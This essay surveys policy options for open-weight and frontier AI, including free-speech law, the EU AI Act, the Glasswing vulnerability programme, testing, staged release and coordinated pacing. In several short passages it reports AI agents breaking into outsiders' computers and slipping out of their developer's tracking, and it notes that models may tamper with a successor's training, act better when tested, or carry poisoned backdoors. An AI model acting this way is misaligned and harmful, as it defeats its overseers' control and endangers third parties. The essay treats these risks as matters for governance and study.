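The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. It also gives Americans some right to receive material from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. If model weights are speech, a law against publishing or downloading them would face a serious challenge.

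The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep the software from foreigners. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Because printed books weren't subject to the export controls, his supporters published the source code as a book, and people in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

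Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour, finding that the government's licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court had decided. A few months later, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that a government may have good reasons to regulate what code does.

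In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a magazine to take down a program it had posted that broke the copy protection on DVDs, along with links to other copies. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because it was aimed at what the program did. The government could make a similar argument for removing a dangerous model from Hugging Face.

Weights probably have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because people write and read source code, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading trillions of numbers. The two judges who ruled for Bernstein stressed that they weren't calling all software expressive. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and developers choose which values a model expresses. The earlier cases don't settle the question, though courts would probably be more sceptical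 of requiring a licence to publish any weights than of a narrow ban on models that had failed a test for helping to make biological weapons.

### Where the comparison with encryption fails

Defenders of open models often see the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s as a warning, and some of that warning applies to AI. The controls put American companies at a disadvantage while foreign ones sold strong encryption anyway. They also made honest users less safe, because American companies sold deliberately weakened versions abroad. In 1995, a French student broke a message protected by one of these versions in eight days. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old weak encryption.

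Encryption mainly protects people. It can hide a criminal's messages, but its spread also made online banking and shopping possible, and one person's use of it rarely endangers anyone else. A model that finds software weaknesses helps attackers as well as defenders, and one that could guide someone through making a virus might help attackers far more than defenders. So the benefits of spreading encryption are weak evidence that spreading such models would be beneficial.

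Frontier models also have far fewer possible suppliers than encryption software did. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself on an ordinary computer, so a government would have had to watch every programmer. Only a few companies can train a frontier model from scratch, and they need chips that governments can count. Controls on new models could therefore work better than controls on encryption did. As training an equally capable model becomes cheaper, more people will be able to do it, and the comparison with encryption will become more accurate.

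### The European Union's partial exemptions

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It exempts some developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

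The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The EU has done what MacCarthy wants the United States to do, at least for the largest models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the EU gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

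Kimi K3.1 Pro probably gets no exemption. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so a model with 104 billion active weights passes 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, which is a normal amount for a large model. Its licence might also disqualify it, because under European Commission guidance a licence isn't free and open-source if some commercial users need separate permission, as they do under Moonshot's.

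The Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it may have trouble collecting from a Chinese company with no European office. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model could comply as quickly as Anthropic did in June, but the developer of an open model could only take down its own download page.

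## Which policies could work while several developers and open models exist?

If several companies keep training frontier models and anyone can download a slightly older one, most of the remaining policies work by giving people more time, so how much they achieve depends on how people use it.

### Preparing defences before a capability spreads

Toner would use the adaptation buffer for large defensive projects, many of which don't involve AI. She suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, planning for recovery from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch because she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

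Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to do this for software. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it lacked safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing the model's hacking skills. It gave about 50 organisations early access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

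Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported about 530 serious weaknesses to their maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious weakness takes about two weeks to repair. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code repaired more than 2,100 weaknesses in three weeks.

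By October, Glasswing partners had reported at least 129,000 verified weaknesses, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches so far and says the data come from only 33 organisations.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is scathing about the open-source side of the project. It reports that in early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe real vulnerabilities.

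Comparing 217 with 37,966 is too harsh, since nobody has verified most of the findings. About 1,670 were also duplicates of weaknesses other people had reported, and some of those people had presumably fixed them. But the duplicates are also worrying, because if other defenders are finding the same weaknesses, attackers can find them too.

A head start is long enough only if defenders can finish preparing before it ends. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous capability in January, an open-weight model matches it four months later, and defenders, starting that January, need 12 months to prepare. Attackers would have eight months to use the open model before the defences were ready. To close that gap, someone would have to delay the open release by eight months, or the defenders would have to finish in four months.

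A combination of these measures would also work. If the delay is *d* months, defenders are warned *h* months before the closed model arrives, and they work *s* times as fast, the defence is ready in time when *h* + 4 + *d* is at least 12/*s*. With a two-month delay and two months' warning, defenders would have eight months, so they would have to work only one and a half times as fast.

Glasswing's own figures suggest that defenders are patching too slowly. Participants released roughly 1,550 patches a month between April and early October. At that rate, fixing the 33,000 or so weaknesses rated high or critical would take about 21 months, even if nobody spent any time on minor ones. But Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after five months, so defenders would have had to work about four times as fast to finish first. This estimate is crude. Some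 patches go unreported and defenders can start with the software that matters most, but patches protect only the people who install them.

Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding weaknesses to fixing them and getting the patches installed. That seems right, since finding them is no longer the slow part. The timing is much worse in biology. If a defence takes four years and the buffer is four months, defenders would have to work 12 times as fast, or somebody would have to delay the open release by 44 months.

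Early access mainly reduces misuse. Better-secured software also makes it harder for a stray AI agent to break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but it offers little protection against a system that can outwit its developers. Early access also concentrates some power, because whoever grants it decides who gets protected first. Under the programme that replaced Glasswing in October, Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the organisations that want the least restricted access. A European power company might reasonably worry about how soon it would be approved.

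### Testing models by what they can do

A government that wants to delay dangerous releases needs a way to identify them. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing for both open and closed models. Qualified third parties would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency, similar to the US regulator that inspects aircraft, could then block or withdraw a model.

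Open and closed models could face the same test and still get different results. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a virus. If it is closed and its filters reliably block such requests, a regulator might allow it. An open-weight version would have to be safe even after other people had trained away its refusals and improved it.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the White House's decision in August to leave open models out of its voluntary testing. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. This is a good reason to test them differently, but not much of a reason to exempt open models from testing.

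AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* raises a more practical concern that rules about model safeguards discourage open developers far more than closed ones. It recommends relying more on defences outside the model, such as fraud detection by banks and suppliers' controls on the ingredients of weapons. Toner wants much the same measures, and a country could adopt them along with testing. But until these defences work, they don't help a regulator decide what to do about a model that is ready for release now.

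Mandatory testing can fail if the testers are too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one untested if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers finished four models a month and CAISI could evaluate two, half would go out untested without anyone breaking a rule. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

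Tests just before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The testing organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company developing it long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. So testing is more useful against misuse than against loss of control, unless outsiders can examine models during training.

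The Chinese developers of the strongest open models would have to take part too. Anthropic accepts that testing would need to be global to be effective. An agency that can block releases would also have considerable power over companies, and a president could use that power to reward friends. The June order against Fable is a reason for published criteria and a right of appeal.

### Releasing a model in stages

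A regulator that can only approve or refuse a release will sometimes have to choose between publishing something risky and denying it to researchers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would allow more openness as the evidence of safety gets better:

- Anyone could download a model that met the safety standard.
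- Only vetted researchers could download a model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data.
- Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use and study it without getting the weights.
- Some models might be too dangerous for any kind of open release, and most of the world might never have access to them.

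This plan needs an agreed standard, which doesn't exist. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. This shows how much depended on each company's own judgement, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set interim thresholds, because formal international standards take too long.

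Vetted downloads can leak, as LLaMA's weights did in 2023. If 200 laboratories hold a model's weights and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A sandbox avoids most of this risk but gives researchers less independence, because its owner can watch what they do and shut them out.

Thinking Machines Lab has adopted a version of the idea. According to SmarterX, the company plans to start with monitored access through its own service and widen this to a full release of the weights only if the evidence supports it. In November it decided to let outsiders finish testing Inkling 2 Small before publishing the weights, which fits this plan. A company can adopt such a plan by itself, but it can't make its competitors delay their own releases.

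As a cheaper way to help researchers, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, on which outsiders could develop safety methods. The paper cites research in which methods developed on small models also worked on much larger ones. It is unclear whether they would work for dangers that appear only in the largest models.

Staged release addresses misuse by slowing the spread of weights, and it lets more people study how models might escape control. Its effect on concentrated power is mixed, because more people get access than if the model stayed closed, but the developer or a government still decides who gets it.

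### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

American AI companies want legal protection so they can cooperate on security. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and their lawyers worry that this could cover agreements about safety. According to Just Security, the problem got worse in late 2024, when federal authorities withdrew their guidance on how competitors may collaborate. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, perhaps because of the antitrust risk.

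Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering companies protection from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators have found each model safe enough. The protection would let the companies work together against theft and distillation. Customers could run American models on their own hardware or choose among competing hosts, which would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

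Part of the appeal is that people know little about how the Chinese alternatives were trained. The institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden weakness in a language model. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has done this.

A model released under this scheme would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's trade secrets. The institute calls the range of models that meet these conditions narrow, and that range may disappear. Suppose evaluators consider models safe to publish if they score no more than 60 on a test of hacking ability. If the best Chinese open model scores 50, an American company can publish one that scores 55. Once the best Chinese model scores 65, any model that beats it exceeds the limit. The evaluators would then be under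 pressure to raise the limit, and they could fairly say that the marginal risk was small.

Companies could also decline the trade. A company that earns billions from closed models might prefer to accept the legal risk, and the government would then get open releases only from companies with less revenue to lose. The plan would do most to reduce dependence on a few sellers. It could make misuse harder if cooperation prevented thefts, or easier if the evaluators were lenient. Its effect on loss of control would depend on whether the companies used their protection for safety research.

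In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and instead propose rules for structuring safety talks.

### Rules for large developers

Several governments have laws that impose duties on large AI companies without limiting how many developers there can be. Under California's SB 53, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold, according to Lawfare. The Decoder describes Illinois's SB 315 as a transparency bill like the other two, and Anthropic backed all three.

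The EU's duties for models with systemic risk don't depend on revenue, and they start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They probably cover the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, while California's rules probably don't, however much Moonshot earns. To pass California's threshold, the model would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training, far more than developers normally use.

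A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but it may also exempt a developer that gives away a powerful model and earns little from it. Lawfare reports that some start-ups dispute whether the exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. A large customer might, for example, ask every supplier for paperwork that the law requires only from the biggest. A company whose revenue passes $500 million also takes on all the extra duties at once.

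These laws mostly require companies to disclose information, so a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Amodei now thinks transparency isn't enough, so he wants an agency with the power to block releases. Incident reports could still have helped in the summer of 2026. A regulator that heard about the agents' message board in June might have asked why the tests were continuing, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the board as an incident worth reporting.

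Disclosure therefore helps more against loss of control than against misuse. It also gives outsiders information they can use to restrain powerful companies, and it leaves those companies with competitors.

### Slowing down together

Rival developers could also agree to slow frontier development. Amodei took up the idea in September, after the employees' open letter in July. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, but it doesn't propose a moratorium.

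Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises Amodei's plan. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei admits would be much harder.

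Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he also said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That very different policy would delay misuse, but companies would still build and use the more capable systems internally, which is where OpenAI lost track of its agents. It would also widen the gap in capabilities between the companies and everyone else.

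By early December, the companies had made visible progress only on access for outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so the terms may have improved late in the negotiations.

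OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of what Altman promised. For instance, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

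Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank examiners have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas Anthropic can carry on even if METR publishes an alarming report.

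None of these agreements slows anything down by itself. They would be useful for a later agreement that did, because each company would want someone it trusted to check that the others were keeping to the limit. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. But a law would need the President's signature, and he has rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the President as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to exclude China and preserve an American monopoly.

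A slowdown that covers only the leading closed developers would delay dangerous capabilities, but it could also shorten the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its release to everyone. Suppose closed and open models both gain 3 points a month on some index, and open models are 12 points behind, a lag of four months. If closed developers slow to 1 point a month and open developers don't slow, the gap shrinks by 2 points a month and is gone in six months. Open developers might also slow down if they rely heavily on distillation, since they would have weaker models to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

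### Would coordinated pacing be a cartel?

In a cartel, competitors agree to restrict what they sell so they can charge more. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to release new models half as often, they would be doing something close to this, whatever their reasons. American courts don't readily accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers said low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a group of competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

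Companies are still free to ask Congress to slow them all down, and Amodei says regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective way to do this. The American Conservative calls even this a cartel. Whether that is fair depends on the rule. A limit on how fast anyone may advance beyond the present frontier would bind the leaders and let others catch up, while a rule that allowed only existing frontier companies to do large training runs would protect them from competition.

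Karpf makes a simpler objection, that the industry can't be trusted to police itself. Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its self-interest is a good reason to have someone else set the limits and choose the evaluators, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Pacing isn't centralisation as long as anyone who follows the rules may train a frontier model. It would become centralisation if only a short list of authorised developers could do so or, on the broader definition some people prefer, if a central body had to approve every large training run. Private promises could also lead to a single project without any government order, if every company kept one like OpenAI's. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious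 project that gets close to AGI first, and to start helping it.

### The options compared

The table assumes that each policy works about as well as its supporters could realistically hope, and that today's open-weight models remain available.

| Option | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive preparation | Reduces harm if repairs outpace the spread of the capability; much slower in biology | Helps against stray agents, but little against a system that can outwit its developers | Small effect, though someone chooses who gets early access |
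| Capability testing | Can stop dangerous releases by developers the regulator has power over | Helps mainly if testing begins during training | Gives the regulator power over companies |
| Tiered release | Delays the spread of weights until someone leaks them | Lets more researchers study dangerous models | Wider access than closed models, but someone vets the users |
| Antitrust protection for open releases | Could go either way, depending on how strict the evaluators are | Helps only if companies cooperate on safety research | Reduces dependence on a few sellers, but brings the leaders closer together |
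| Disclosure laws for large developers | Little direct effect | Reveals incidents, but doesn't stop training | Keeps several developers and tells outsiders more about them |
| Coordinated pacing | Delays new capabilities, but may shorten the buffer | Could help a great deal if it covers internal work and includes China | Could protect the leaders from competition if they write the rules |
| Single national project | Makes theft by criminals harder; foreign open models remain | Ends the domestic race, but leaves no domestic rivals to contain a failure | Greatly increases it |
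| Unrestricted release | Increases it, especially in biology | More people can study models, but nobody can withdraw a faulty one | Reduces dependence on closed developers, though the owners of compute keep much of their power |
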